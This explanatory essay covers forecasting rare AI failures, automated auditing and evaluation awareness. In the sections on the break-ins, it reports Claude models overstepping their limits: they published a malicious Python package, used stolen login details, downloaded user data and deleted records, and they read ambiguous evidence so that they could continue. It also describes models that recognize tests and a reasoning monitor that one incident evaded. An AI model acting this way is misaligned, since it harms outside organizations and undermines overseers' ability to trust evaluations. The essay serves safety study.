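Small risks from many requests can add up, so the riskiest request is only part of the danger. If 100,000 requests each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful reply. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk.

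The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 requests for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. They used tests of 900 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

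In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete replies and checked them for useful instructions. The forecasts' average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The method assumes that test and real requests come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues leave changes in that distribution to later work. Their largest extrapolation covered about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would cover six. The forecast extends a line fitted to ten points, so a small error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended.

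### Kinds of request that the test never included

A forecast can fail even when the distribution doesn't change, because the test may be too small to contain some rare kind of request. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real messages to chatbots, all marked as toxic, and scored each message by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest message was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a test of 250 messages gave a forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set of 2,050.

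Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast's error into three parts. Chance in which requests are sampled for the test usually makes the forecast too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only a small share of forecasts were underestimates. A tail that curves instead of following a straight line can make the forecast too high or too low. If the test is missing a rare, risky kind of request, the forecast is always too low, because the ten highest scores then come from ordinary requests and contain no information about the missing kind. A guided test has the same weakness when its failure predictor overlooks a kind of failure.

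The researchers therefore trained the model so that its risks would be easier to forecast. At each training step, they split a set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, used the test set to forecast the highest risks in the deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. They prevented the model from reducing this error simply by becoming riskier.

One experiment used a reinforcement-learning agent in a gridworld. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, and the rest had none. A test of 96 layouts had an 87% chance of including no trapped layout, while a deployment of 1,920 would include about three. The new training reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold and the agent's worst regret to less than a third. Ordinary training for higher reward reduced the forecast error just as much, about 15-fold. After a simple correction learned from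 earlier sets of layouts, however, the reductions were 52-fold with the new training and 26-fold with ordinary training. The new training needed sets of layouts large enough to include trapped ones. The method can make a known kind of danger more predictable, but it doesn't protect against a kind that nobody thought to include.

### What automated audits count

Estimates and forecasts both need a sample that resembles real use. DeepMind's simulator supplied one for the humanoid, but there is no agreed distribution of the requests a general-purpose assistant will receive, and those requests change as people find new uses for it.

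Automated auditing tools instead look for failures in scenarios they generate. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one such tool, Petri, in 2025. In Petri, one language model plays the users and the software around the model being tested, and another scores the resulting conversations. Such tools find examples of deception and of attempts to get around human oversight, which engineers can study closely. They can also report the share of scenarios that went wrong, but this share is not a failure probability, because the tools generate scenarios to provoke failures. Using importance weights to convert the share into a failure probability would require knowing how often each scenario occurs in real use.

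Anthropic has also used automated review to look for failures that had already happened. It reported on July 30, 2026, that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The review missed some runs, and a fourth incident came to light in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes the wider search that followed. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

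The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts scanned. The three incidents in the first review involved six runs, about one in 23,500. When Anthropic later recreated the conditions of one incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. These rates describe much the same behaviour but differ widely because each covers a different set of situations. None of them measures how often customers would encounter the problem, which Anthropic considers unlikely in ordinary use.

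### Break-ins during a misconfigured test

All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside company, in which the model had to find secret information hidden on another machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that customers' versions have.

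In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in its written reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model stopped once it worked out that the systems were real. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its stopping may have been luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

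Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never run an exercise that both mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. A search like DeepMind's would not have helped, because nobody meant the exercises to include such a situation. The open connection also does not fully explain the failure. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

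The incidents also show that failures can be hard to recognize without a simulator that scores each episode. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. After a longer analysis, it judged that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and called the behaviour misaligned. A new type of automatic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, caught such behaviour reliably in tests. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization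 that evaluates AI systems.

### Models that can recognize a test

The joint readings that DeepMind's humanoid received did not show whether it was being tested, but a language model may act on any sign that its instructions or surroundings are artificial.

Anthropic examined this by rerunning Mythos 5 from chosen points in the incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a recreated version of the scenario, always after stating that the environment was simulated. Since they were right, the 30% may overstate how often they would act harmfully on real systems. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model behaves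 in use is an open research problem.

The estimate could also be too low. Wu and Hilton share the concern that a model might behave well only until it detects signs of real use. If such a model failed on one in 1,000 real requests, it would fail about a million times in a billion requests, however many test requests it had passed. Importance weights cannot correct this, because the inputs that cause the failures never occur in the test.

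Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophe over a distribution of inputs wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model could receive in use. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that random inputs could not lead the model to satisfy it by accident. But the wider the distribution, the smaller the probabilities a tester has to estimate, and the estimators for random inputs have so far been tested only on language models with at most four layers.
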